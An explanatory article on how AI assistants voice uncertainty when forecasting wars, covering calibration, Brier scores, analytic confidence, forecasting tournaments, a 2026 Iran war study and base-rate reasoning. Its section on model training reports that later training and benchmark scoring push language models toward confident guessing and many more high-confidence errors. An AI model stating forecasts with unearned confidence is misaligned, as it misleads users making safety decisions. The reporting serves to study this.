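# How an AI assistant should voice uncertainty when asked to predict wars and crises

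## What a forecast is and how it is judged

A forecast is a statement about an event whose outcome nobody yet knows. People now ask AI assistants to forecast wars and crises, such as whether two countries will be at war by summer, when an air strike will come, or how a siege will end. These assistants are conversational programs built on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Their answers are rarely certain, and deciding how they should voice that uncertainty involves both language and measurement. Most of the concepts come from older fields. Weather forecasters worked out how to score probabilities, intelligence analysts developed rules for reporting them to officials, and psychologists ran tournaments to find out who estimates them well.

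### Answers that can turn out wrong

Suppose a user asks, "Will these two countries be at war by summer?" and the assistant replies that war is possible. That reply will be right whether or not war comes, since possible things often fail to happen. It fits a 2% chance as well as a 70% one, so a person deciding whether to move their family out of a border town learns only that the assistant does not rule war out. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* includes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's parody of such forecasts, that aliens "may" attack the Earth tomorrow. Readers also differ in the probability they take "possible" to mean. In research cited in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), the middle half of people's interpretations covered as many as 43 percentage points.

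A hedge is any wording that weakens a claim, whether or not it gives a definite probability. "Possible", "may" and "could" are hedges. "There is about a 20% chance of war" is also a hedge, but an informative one. "Unlikely" is an informative hedge too when writer and reader share a definition, as American intelligence analysts do. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines it as a probability of 20 to 45%.

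A probability forecast attaches a number between 0 and 100% to an event. The number means little until the event has resolution criteria, a written rule for deciding whether it has happened by a given date. "At war by summer" has none, so it is unclear whether a skirmish between patrols would count, or whether summer begins on 1 June or three weeks later. A usable version would be "fighting between the two armies will kill at least 100 people before 30 June, according to a named source". Mellers and colleagues give a simpler example, whether Bashar al-Assad would be ousted from Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, need such rules to determine who gets paid. ODNI asks analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome so that someone can later check the judgment.

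A precisely defined event may not be the one the user cares about. A forecast with a threshold of 100 battle deaths, for example, doesn't cover a blockade or an air raid that kills 60. An assistant that gives a number also has to tell the user which event the number is for.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, of the events they give a 20% chance, about one in five happen. Calibration is a property of a forecaster's whole record, and a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing about any particular case.

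Suppose two countries have an old border dispute, and serious fighting breaks out in ten of 100 months. The base rate, which is how often this kind of event has happened in comparable past cases, is then 10% a month. A forecaster who says 10% every month is perfectly calibrated, but gives the same probability to a month when both armies mobilise as to a quiet month. Now suppose a colleague says 40% in 20 tense months, with fighting in eight of them, and 2.5% in the other 80, with fighting in two. The colleague is calibrated too, but also has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not, which makes the colleague's forecasts more useful to people living near the border.

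Discrimination can also exist without calibration. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20%, and only half of the forecasts of 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but their highest probabilities were much too high.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If events that a forecaster calls 90% likely happen about half the time, a reader who knows this record can treat "90%" as an even chance. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can in principle always restore calibration but can't improve resolution, the power of forecasts to separate situations that turn out differently. (Resolution in this sense is closely related to discrimination and has nothing to do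 with resolution criteria.) For example, if a forecaster gives every situation a 10% chance of war, correcting that number can't show which situations are more dangerous.

The same weakness can appear in an assistant's prose. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a system that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling good answers from bad. The paper adds that uniform hedging gives no signal. If an assistant calls every crisis "highly uncertain", its user cannot tell the worrying ones from the rest.

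### The Brier score

Brier's paper also introduced the measure that most forecasting research still uses. For yes-or-no questions the modern form is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does.

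| Stated probability | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 55% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.003 |

The last two rows correspond to an example in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026). Forecasts of 55% and 95% both amount to "yes", so a simple count of right and wrong answers would treat them alike. The Brier score squares the error, so if the event doesn't happen, the 95% forecast gets a penalty about three times as large. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. Making the number more dramatic or more cautious brings no expected gain.

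The score depends on both calibration and discrimination. The forecaster who said 10% in each of the 100 months averages 0.09, and the colleague who picked out the tense months averages 0.0675. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference comes from discrimination. In the standard formula that Li and colleagues use, the score for any record equals a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes were to begin with. For the colleague, that is 0 − 0.0225 + 0.09 = 0.0675.

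Because of that last term, a Brier score means little on its own. Li and colleagues gave several language models resolved prediction-market questions without letting them search the web. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" for every question scored 0.216. The models did better than that, but by much less than a score of about 0.19 might suggest on its own. The problem is worse for rare events. If war breaks out in one month out of a hundred, a forecaster who says 0% every month scores 0.01, which looks nearly perfect even though the forecaster missed the only war.

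The Brier score has two versions, so readers comparing scores across publications need to know which one each publication uses. Brier added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his scores are exactly double the modern ones. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A constant 30% forecast scored 0.42 on his scale (0.21 on today's), and the actual forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095 on today's). The versions are easy to mix up. For the Assad question, Mellers and colleagues write out the two-outcome sum but print the one-outcome result.

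### What a single outcome can show

When war follows a 10% forecast, the forecaster gets a squared error of 0.81, and users may well feel misled. But one in ten of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 10% do happen, and this war may have been one of them. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner discuss a well-known case in the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015). A prediction market had put a 75% chance on the US Supreme Court striking down President Obama's health-care law. When the court upheld it, a *New York Times* columnist called the forecast wrong, although the market had given that outcome a 25% chance.

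A single outcome still provides some evidence. If one forecaster said 10% and another said 60%, the outbreak of war favours the one who said 60% by six to one, and it refutes anyone who said 0%. But it cannot show that 10% was a bad estimate given what people knew at the time. Judging that requires a record of many forecasts. If a calibrated forecaster gives twenty independent events a 10% chance each, about two should happen, and six or more would happen only about 1% of the time. Twenty forecasts about one regional crisis are a weaker test than this arithmetic implies, because one war can set off another, which makes the outcomes correlated.

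### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Two people can state the same probability and know very different amounts. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) gives the example of an analyst who says a candidate has a 50% chance of winning an election. The analyst may be relying on a rigorous study that showed the race is even, or may have studied nothing and have no reason to favour either side. The likelihood (how probable the event is) is the same in both cases, but the analytic confidence (how good the evidence behind the estimate is) is much higher in the first.

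When a decision cannot wait, standard decision theory treats an uninformed forecast of 50% the same as a well-studied one. The difference matters when the decision maker can wait or look for more information, because an hour's reading might move the uninformed forecast to 20% or 80% but will probably leave the well-studied one near 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide analytic confidence into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of views a reasonable person could hold, and how far new information might shift the estimate. An assistant can express this in ordinary language by saying "about 50%, but I have found almost no recent reporting, and news of troop movements would change my estimate a lot".

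Intelligence agencies have struggled to keep likelihood and confidence distinct. ODNI tells analysts to explain both but forbids them to put a degree of likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. A 2024 paper from the National Intelligence University, a school for American intelligence officers, reports that the confusion persisted among analysts as well as readers. In the paper's invented example, an analyst can sensibly judge with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but it makes no sense to judge with low confidence that Sylvania "almost certainly will invade".

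A judgment can be nearly certain and still be offered with low confidence. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President Bush on al-Kibar, a site in Syria where reports placed a nuclear reactor under construction. As Friedman and Zeckhauser retell it, Hayden had no doubt that the site belonged to a weapons programme, but he could find none of the programme's other parts and so offered the judgment with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike. Near-certainty on thin evidence is coherent when general knowledge supports the estimate, as when a doctor tells an untested patient that a very rare disease is very unlikely. General knowledge can't support near-certainty that an army will invade tomorrow, because invasions on any given day are rare. The near-certainty has to come from evidence about this army, and giving the prediction with low confidence amounts to admitting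 that this evidence is poor.

Machine-learning researchers use "confidence" in yet another sense, for the probability that a model's answer is correct.

### How an assistant produces its answer

A human analyst usually forms a view and then words it, but a language model can word a forecast without first making an explicit estimate. During pretraining, the developer runs large amounts of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Many current models first write out some reasoning by the same process, which may include an explicit estimate but doesn't have to. The word "unlikely" can appear because it often comes next in such sentences.

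Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant, a stage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits with a growing share of recent improvements. In one common method, people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. This can change how confident the answers sound without changing the information behind them. According to research reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), pretrained models are generally well calibrated when they predict the next piece of text, later training damages this, and the rating models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct. Benchmarks also encourage confident answers. Most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, as *Calibration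 as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured the effect on 22,267 factual queries. Models from five families each made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors before the later training, and 10 to 35 times as many after it. The queries had known answers, so the size of the increase may differ for forecasts of war, but the finding is a reason to distrust a firm tone in either setting.

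One way to measure a model's own estimate, apart from its words, is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures the model's confidence in a claim as the share of fresh answers that do not contradict it, and compares that with how decisively the model worded the claim. Suppose an assistant is asked in ten fresh conversations whether there will be a war by summer, and it says no six times and yes four times, each time without qualification. A user who sees only one of those answers cannot tell that they were split. Even if all ten answers agreed, they could be wrong.

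Web search gives the assistant news from after its training. The assistant sends queries, and software puts the text it finds into the model's input before the model writes its reply. The model then has to weigh that text against what it learned in training, and Yona and colleagues argue that it can do this well only if it has some measure of its own uncertainty. A search can answer a question of fact, but not whether a war will start next month, so even after a thorough search the assistant still has to make an estimate and choose words for it.

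## How accurately AI systems forecast wars and crises

An assistant that gives a war a 20% chance deserves trust only if similar forecasts have been accurate in the past. Researchers usually judge AI forecasts by comparing them with people's, and some people forecast much better than others.

### How well people forecast

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, recruited more than 2,000 people, who made nearly a million forecasts about international politics. They were moderately overconfident on the whole, and outcomes they considered 95% likely happened about 85% of the time (Friedman, 2025, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*). One group, whom the project called superforecasters, did much better and has become the standard against which researchers measure AI.

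Professionals have stronger reasons than volunteers to get such judgments right, but Tetlock found that experts tend to take full credit for judgments that look wise afterwards and explain away their failures, so they learn little from them. Friedman tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all attending military colleges. Each participant read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

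Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated higher were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. They were even more overconfident about forecasts than about facts, although Friedman could not make the two sets equally difficult. Using words instead of percentages didn't help, since statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

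The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement they were given was true. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs, they added up to 110%. People may therefore give a higher chance of war when asked "Will there be a war?" than when asked "Will the peace hold?"

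Some officials, picked at random, spent about two minutes reading a warning about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their forecasts scored an average of 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. They would still have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

The officials were giving quick survey answers, and careful analysis can produce different results. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. The officials' snap judgments are a low standard for an AI system compared with superforecasters' predictions.

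### ForecastBench and the parity dispute

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI forecasters that has also scored superforecasters. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from data series such as share prices or the ACLED project's records of political violence. The other half are "market questions", which come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Its organisers think market questions are in some ways the better test of judgment, because many concern one-off events. Dataset questions favour machines that can look up a lot of data and work out base rates.

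In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

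Calling the systems "indistinguishable" from superforecasters is a weaker claim than calling them equal, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The institute tested whether the gap between each system and the superforecasters was larger than luck would explain. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind entries, it was between 0.14 and 0.16. The institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

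Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, and AI systems had improved since then. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss and revise them, and teams beat individuals in the Good Judgment Project's own experiments. The company also disputed the choice of questions. Two of the market questions, whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, don't resemble the crises that its clients ask about.

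The objection is reasonable because only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters answered have resolved, and the comparison with newer systems depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The best human teams might still be ahead, but that wouldn't mean the AI systems forecast badly. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would address the complaint about dates. Its results do not appear to have come out by early December.

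Market prices provide an up-to-date human forecast for comparison. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, compared 527 entries with the market price on the day their forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries did worse than the price and none did demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. The comparison put entrants at a slight disadvantage, because ForecastBench had given them a price ten days older. About half of the questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered the answers nearly certain.

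A *Financial Times* test, which Good Judgment summarises, found that one AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions as accurately as the market. The system relied heavily on market prices in its reasoning. Superforecasters have beaten the market on those decisions. If a well-used market already has a price for the user's question, an assistant needs a good reason to give a different forecast.

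### Metaculus's tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest called *FutureEval*, in which developers enter automated forecasters, or bots. Professionals whom Metaculus picked for their track records answer some of the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professionals. The p-value was 0.935, so the contest gives almost no evidence that either team was better.

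The points come from a logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. The bots would average −0.26 if they gave 49.9% to actual outcomes that the professionals gave 50%.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Bots' equivalent probability where professionals gave the outcome 50% |
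|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

Most of the improvement came between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The 2026 results no longer support Good Judgment's earlier argument against parity, which was that professionals had led "by a large margin" in every Metaculus contest. That claim was fair for most of the earlier seasons.

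These results are for a team, and single bots are less reliable. In Wilson's individual rankings for the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding forecasters does not help if most of them are poor. The questions also cover many topics besides war. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, gives Tesla's quarterly deliveries as a typical question from the spring season.

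The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament in which people and bots compete on about fifty questions a season, few enough that luck can decide who comes first. Some questions are about war. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives "Will the US attack Iran?" as an example. A system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 cup. On 20 August, with the summer cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points to the best human's 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks AI is now close to top human performance, though he argued the opposite a year earlier. He also warns that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

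### Whether the skill carries over to war

A model could do well on average across questions about elections, share prices and football but still forecast wars poorly. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five models on the conflict that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave each model news published before that moment, and asked 42 questions whose answers they could later check. The war began after the models' training data ended, so the models could not recall what had happened.

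The average score was 0.72. The score is 1 minus the average distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A score of 0.72 means the forecasts were off by 28 percentage points on average, not that 72% of them were right. Answering 50% every time would score 0.50.

Unlike the Brier score, this measure rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.58 by saying 70%, but 0.70 by saying 100%. The paper acknowledges that assertive answers can inflate the results. A forecaster who said 100% to every question would get a score equal to the share of questions that came out "yes", and some questions were almost certain to, such as whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile. The score of 0.72 is therefore better than ignorance, but it can't show whether the models were calibrated.

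Scores averaged 0.79 on questions about energy and trade, and 0.74 on those about the outbreak and early spread of fighting. They averaged 0.67 on questions about other countries being drawn in, and the same on those about political leadership and signals. The paper's explanation is that economic effects follow clearer chains of cause, whereas political questions depend on the intentions of several parties. That is plausible, but the economic average is based on nine questions and the political one on seven, all from the same week of one war.

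One good forecast is little reason to trust a model's next one. On 27 February, the day before the strikes, the models had to weigh a huge American military build-up against reports of progress in talks in Geneva. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave the talks considerable weight when asked whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy before force. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put a much lower probability on sanctions or diplomacy coming first and had the best score for the day, 0.81. Four days later, on questions about whether the war would draw in more countries and more ground troops, it scored 0.35, well below the score for answering 50% every time.

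Many of the questions also lacked proper resolution criteria. They used words like "likely" or "could" and usually gave no date, and the researchers scored them by whether the event had happened by the time they wrote, at least a week later. A model that predicted Britain would join the war in April would have been marked wrong in March.

A larger test defined the event much more precisely and had a more discouraging result. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) used 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. The model received 60 days of conflict data and had to predict whether deaths over the next 14 days would exceed 130% of the recent two-week level. Deaths exceeded that threshold in 65 cases (21%).

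The researchers tested whether reflection improves a model's forecasts by comparing a single answer with two kinds of reflection. In the general kind, the model answered questions about its evidence and could then reconsider its forecast. In the directed kind, the model first named the source of its uncertainty, such as conflicting reports or old data. Software then chose a matching remedy, such as comparing the sources or giving more weight to recent evidence. The number of warnings each version gave can be calculated from the paper's published accuracy figures.

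| Version | Warnings of escalation | Warnings that proved right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 115 | 25 | 22% |
| General reflection | 158 | 33 | 21% |
| Directed reflection | 167 | 44 | 26% |
| Warning in every case | 310 | 65 | 21% |

When the model gave a single answer, its warnings were barely better than the same number issued at random. General reflection caught more escalations only because the model gave more warnings, and the share of warnings that proved right stayed at the base rate. So a user who tells an assistant to "think again" about a war may get a more alarming answer that is no better informed. Directed reflection did somewhat better, but its advantage over a single answer was statistically significant on one test and not on another, and results varied a good deal between countries.

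The probabilities were no more useful than the warnings. After the researchers statistically corrected the model's confidence figures, every version had a Brier score of about 0.166, which is what someone who knew only the base rate would get by saying 21% every time (0.21 × 0.79). Even the corrected figures barely distinguished the cases where the event happened from those where it didn't.

These results come mainly from Llama-3.3-70B, with a partial repeat on GPT-4o. Both models are much older than those behind the 2026 tournament results, so current systems may do much better. The researchers also classed 281 of the 310 cases as hard. The test doesn't compare language models with the statistical models that conflict researchers already use, because the language model received two such models' predictions as evidence. Even with that help, its single answers did no better than the base rate,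 so skill on general questions may not carry over to predicting the timing of violence.

### Conditional questions

Users often ask what would follow an event that hasn't happened yet, such as "If X strikes, will Y retaliate?" The answer is a conditional forecast, a probability that applies only if the event happens. If there is a 30% chance that X strikes, and an 80% chance that Y retaliates if it does, the chance of both is 0.30 × 0.80, or 24%. An assistant that says "80%" without repeating the condition can leave the user believing that war is likely.

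There is little direct evidence on how well AI systems answer conditional questions. The ForecastBench and FutureEval results don't include a separate score for them, and only two of the 42 questions in the 2026 war study contained an "if". One asked whether Iran, if it retaliated, was more likely to bomb American and Israeli territory indiscriminately than to attack American bases. This question was set after the first strikes had taken place. The models averaged 0.80 on the questions for that moment, which was among their best results. However, forecasting a response to a known attack is easier than forecasting a response to one that may never come.

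Before a strike, a forecaster has to imagine what kind of strike it would be and what would have led to it. Iran responded weakly to American strikes in June 2025, and a forecaster who relied on that precedent would have wrongly expected restraint again in 2026. After the February strikes, several models' answers included the argument that the precedent no longer applied, because Iran's leaders had already survived one American attack. A month earlier, answering the same question would have required predicting both the scale of the attack and the change in Iran's thinking.

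Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. A forecast of retaliation after a strike can be scored only if the strike happens, so if 100 possible strikes each have a 10% chance, only about ten of the forecasts can be scored. Until more conditional forecasts have been scored, the best available test is whether an assistant's probabilities are consistent. For example, an assistant that gives a 50% chance of a strike and an 80% chance of retaliation if it happens should give a 40% chance of both, not 25%. De Neufville lists failures to apply probability correctly among the remaining flaws of AI forecasters.

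### A forecasting system and a chat reply

The systems near the top of these tables do much more than an assistant usually does for a quick answer. They use a scaffold, which is software that makes a model search, forecast several times and combine the results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for them, retrieves recent material and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then forecast from what remains, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final number.

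Scaffolds have come to matter more as models have improved. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search for news, give a model the same short prompt five times and combine the answers. The best of these came second out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, behind bots that mostly had more elaborate scaffolds. Letting a model reason for longer also helped. All eight models that Metaculus ran at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting scored better at the higher one.

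ForecastBench's own baseline models run without such tools, and they forecast less accurately when they are not shown the market price. The benchmark converts scores on market questions to a scale on which always answering 50% earns 50 and higher is better. Dominus calculates that these models typically scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The figures cover many rounds and include older models, so they probably understate what a current model can do unaided.

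The work behind a chat reply can range from searching many sources and reasoning at length to producing a probability in seconds from what the assistant learned in training. An assistant can write "about 20%" with the same confidence in either case, but the tournament results are evidence only about assistants that do work similar to that of the tournament systems.

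## How base rates and new evidence yield an estimate

A forecaster can estimate the chance of war by defining what would count as war, finding how often it has happened in comparable cases, adjusting that rate to the period the user asked about, and then raising or lowering it according to the news. An assistant can work through the same steps before it answers. The result is still an estimate, but the user can see the assumptions behind it and which of them matter.

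### What counts as war, and by when

The resolution criteria for a war need a threshold of violence, and many conflict researchers take theirs from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project with records going back to 1946. UCDP defines a state-based armed conflict as one in which two sides, at least one of them a government, fight over control of a government or a territory and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. If at least 1,000 die in battle in a year, the conflict counts as a war. A conflict is interstate only if the original dispute was between governments, so a country that sends troops to help put down a rebellion abroad has not entered an interstate conflict.

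The choice of threshold greatly affects the base rate. In 2025 there were 65 state-based conflicts but only 13 wars, according to an Uppsala University press release on UCDP data. The lower threshold gives a forecaster more past cases to count, while the higher one is closer to what most people mean by war.

UCDP counts civilians who die in crossfire or in the bombing of cities as battle-related deaths, but it counts the deliberate killing of civilians separately, as "one-sided violence". Such violence killed about 76,500 people in 2025, the most since 1994, mainly because of massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. A forecast of battle-related deaths would leave out all of these killings, although someone in a besieged city may fear a massacre more than the battle.

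UCDP applies its threshold to each calendar year, so fighting that runs from one year into the next can go unrecorded as an active conflict. If fighting kills 15 people in December and 15 in January, and nobody else dies in either year, neither year reaches the threshold of 25. For a question about the next six months, an assistant can keep UCDP's threshold and use the user's dates: "at least 25 battle-related deaths between 1 January and 30 June, by UCDP's best estimate". UCDP also publishes low and high estimates, so the resolution criteria should specify which one to use.

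### Which past cases to count

The base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster counts. For a war between two states, the widest class is all pairs of states. The United Nations' 193 members form 18,528 pairs. UCDP counted two interstate conflicts in 2023 and eight in 2025, so even in 2025 about one pair in 2,300 was fighting. That rate is far too low for two neighbours with a border dispute, because most pairs, such as Paraguay and Latvia, have nothing to fight about and no easy way to reach each other.

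Wars are much more common between strategic rivals, which are, roughly, states whose governments see each other as threatening competitors. According to *Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics* (2009), such rivals opposed each other in 58 of the 75 wars since 1816 (77%), and in 41 of the 47 wars in the twentieth century.

To turn that share into a rate, we also need the number of rival pairs, including those at peace. If we assume for illustration that rivals make up 1% of all pairs, there are about 185 of them. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reports eight interstate conflicts in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. The yearly average for 2023 to 2025 is 4.7. If 77% of those were between rivals, about 3.6 of the 185 rival pairs, or 2%, were fighting in a typical year.

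That 2% is rough because it applies a share calculated from two centuries of wars to smaller conflicts in three recent years. It also counts conflicts already under way, such as Russia's war against Ukraine, so it probably overstates the chance that two rivals now at peace will start fighting.

An assistant can also start from the share of crises that become wars. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* lists more than 2,000 disputes from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The project's separate list of wars between states has 95 entries up to 2007, so at most about one dispute in twenty became a war. The rate is probably higher for rivals. If they were involved in half of the disputes and 77% of the wars, about 7% of their disputes became wars.

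| Reference class | Event | Count | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of states, 2023 | At least 25 battle deaths | 2 of 18,528 | 0.01% a year |
| All pairs of states, 2025 | At least 25 battle deaths | 8 of 18,528 | 0.04% a year |
| Rivals, 2023–2025 | At least 25 battle deaths | About 3.6 of 185 (assumed) | About 2% a year |
| States in a militarised dispute, since 1816 | War | 95 of more than 2,000 | Under 5% per dispute |
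| Rivals in a militarised dispute, since 1816 | War | About 73 of 1,000 (assumed) | About 7% per dispute |

Some rows give rates per year and others per dispute, and the events differ in size. Even so, moving from all pairs of states to rivals in a crisis raises the rate more than a hundredfold. Few news reports could justify a change that large, so an assistant that starts from the wrong reference class is unlikely to correct the error by reading the news carefully.

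No rule picks out the correct reference class. A narrow class resembles the present case more closely but contains fewer examples, so its base rate is less reliable. A forecaster can start from two or three classes and see how much the estimates differ. The forecaster must also avoid counting the same fact twice. Someone who chooses the class "rivals in a crisis" because troops are massing at the border has already taken the troops into account and shouldn't raise the estimate again because of them.

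### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real conflict. Two rival states are at peace on 1 January. A user asks whether they will fight by 30 June, with at least 25 battle-related deaths. The forecaster starts from a base rate of 2% a year and converts it to the period in question with the formula

chance within t years = 1 − (1 − p)^t

where p is the yearly rate. The chance of a full year without fighting is 98%. If the risk is the same all year, the chance of half a year without fighting is the square root of 0.98, or about 99%. That leaves about 1% for the six months. Halving the 2% gives almost the same answer here, but simple multiplication fails over long periods. Over fifty years it would make war certain, whereas the formula gives 64%. The formula assumes a steady risk, which is unrealistic in a crisis that may peak within days, so it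 is a poor guide to the probability for a single date.

Now the user mentions that one army has moved field hospitals to the border. Suppose that in similar past cases this happened before 60% of wars and in 6% of the six-month periods that stayed peaceful, making it ten times as common before wars. Out of 1,000 six-month periods, ten would end in fighting, and field hospitals would have moved in six of them. The other 990 would stay peaceful, but hospitals would have moved in about 59 of those too. Fighting would therefore follow in six of the 65 periods in which hospitals moved, or about 9%.

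Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the same result in one line:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times as common the evidence is before wars as otherwise

Suppose the base rate of war is 1%, and field hospitals at the border are ten times as likely before a war as in peacetime. Finding them raises the odds of war from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. Most alarms are false even with fairly strong evidence, because peaceful periods vastly outnumber those that end in war. A forecaster who remembers the preparations before famous wars but forgets the exercises that came to nothing will overestimate how strongly such preparations point to war. The absence of a warning sign is also evidence, and finding no field hospitals would lower the estimate from 1% to about 0.4%.

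Both inputs are uncertain, so the forecaster should vary them. The 2% base rate includes wars already under way, so 1% a year is also reasonable. Using 1% lowers the final estimate from about 9% to about 5%.

| Base rate per year | Evidence 5 times as common before wars | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 4% | 9% | 17% | 29% |

If the assistant said only "9%", the user wouldn't see how much the result depends on these choices. A fairer answer is "roughly 5 to 10%", with a sentence explaining that the estimate is based on how often rivals have fought and on the reported movement of field hospitals. The range should be wider if the assistant finds the more extreme values in the table plausible. Even the highest value is well below 50%, so on this calculation the assistant should not tell the user that war is the likely outcome.

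The largest mistakes come from treating related reports as separate evidence. Suppose an embassy also sends its staff home, which is also ten times as common before wars as at other times. If the two signs were independent, the ratios would multiply to 100 and the estimate would rise to 50%. But if the embassy acted because it had seen the field hospitals, its decision adds little, and the estimate should stay near 9%. Similarly, dozens of articles about a crisis often repeat one official's remark, so an assistant needs to work out how many original sources the articles have.

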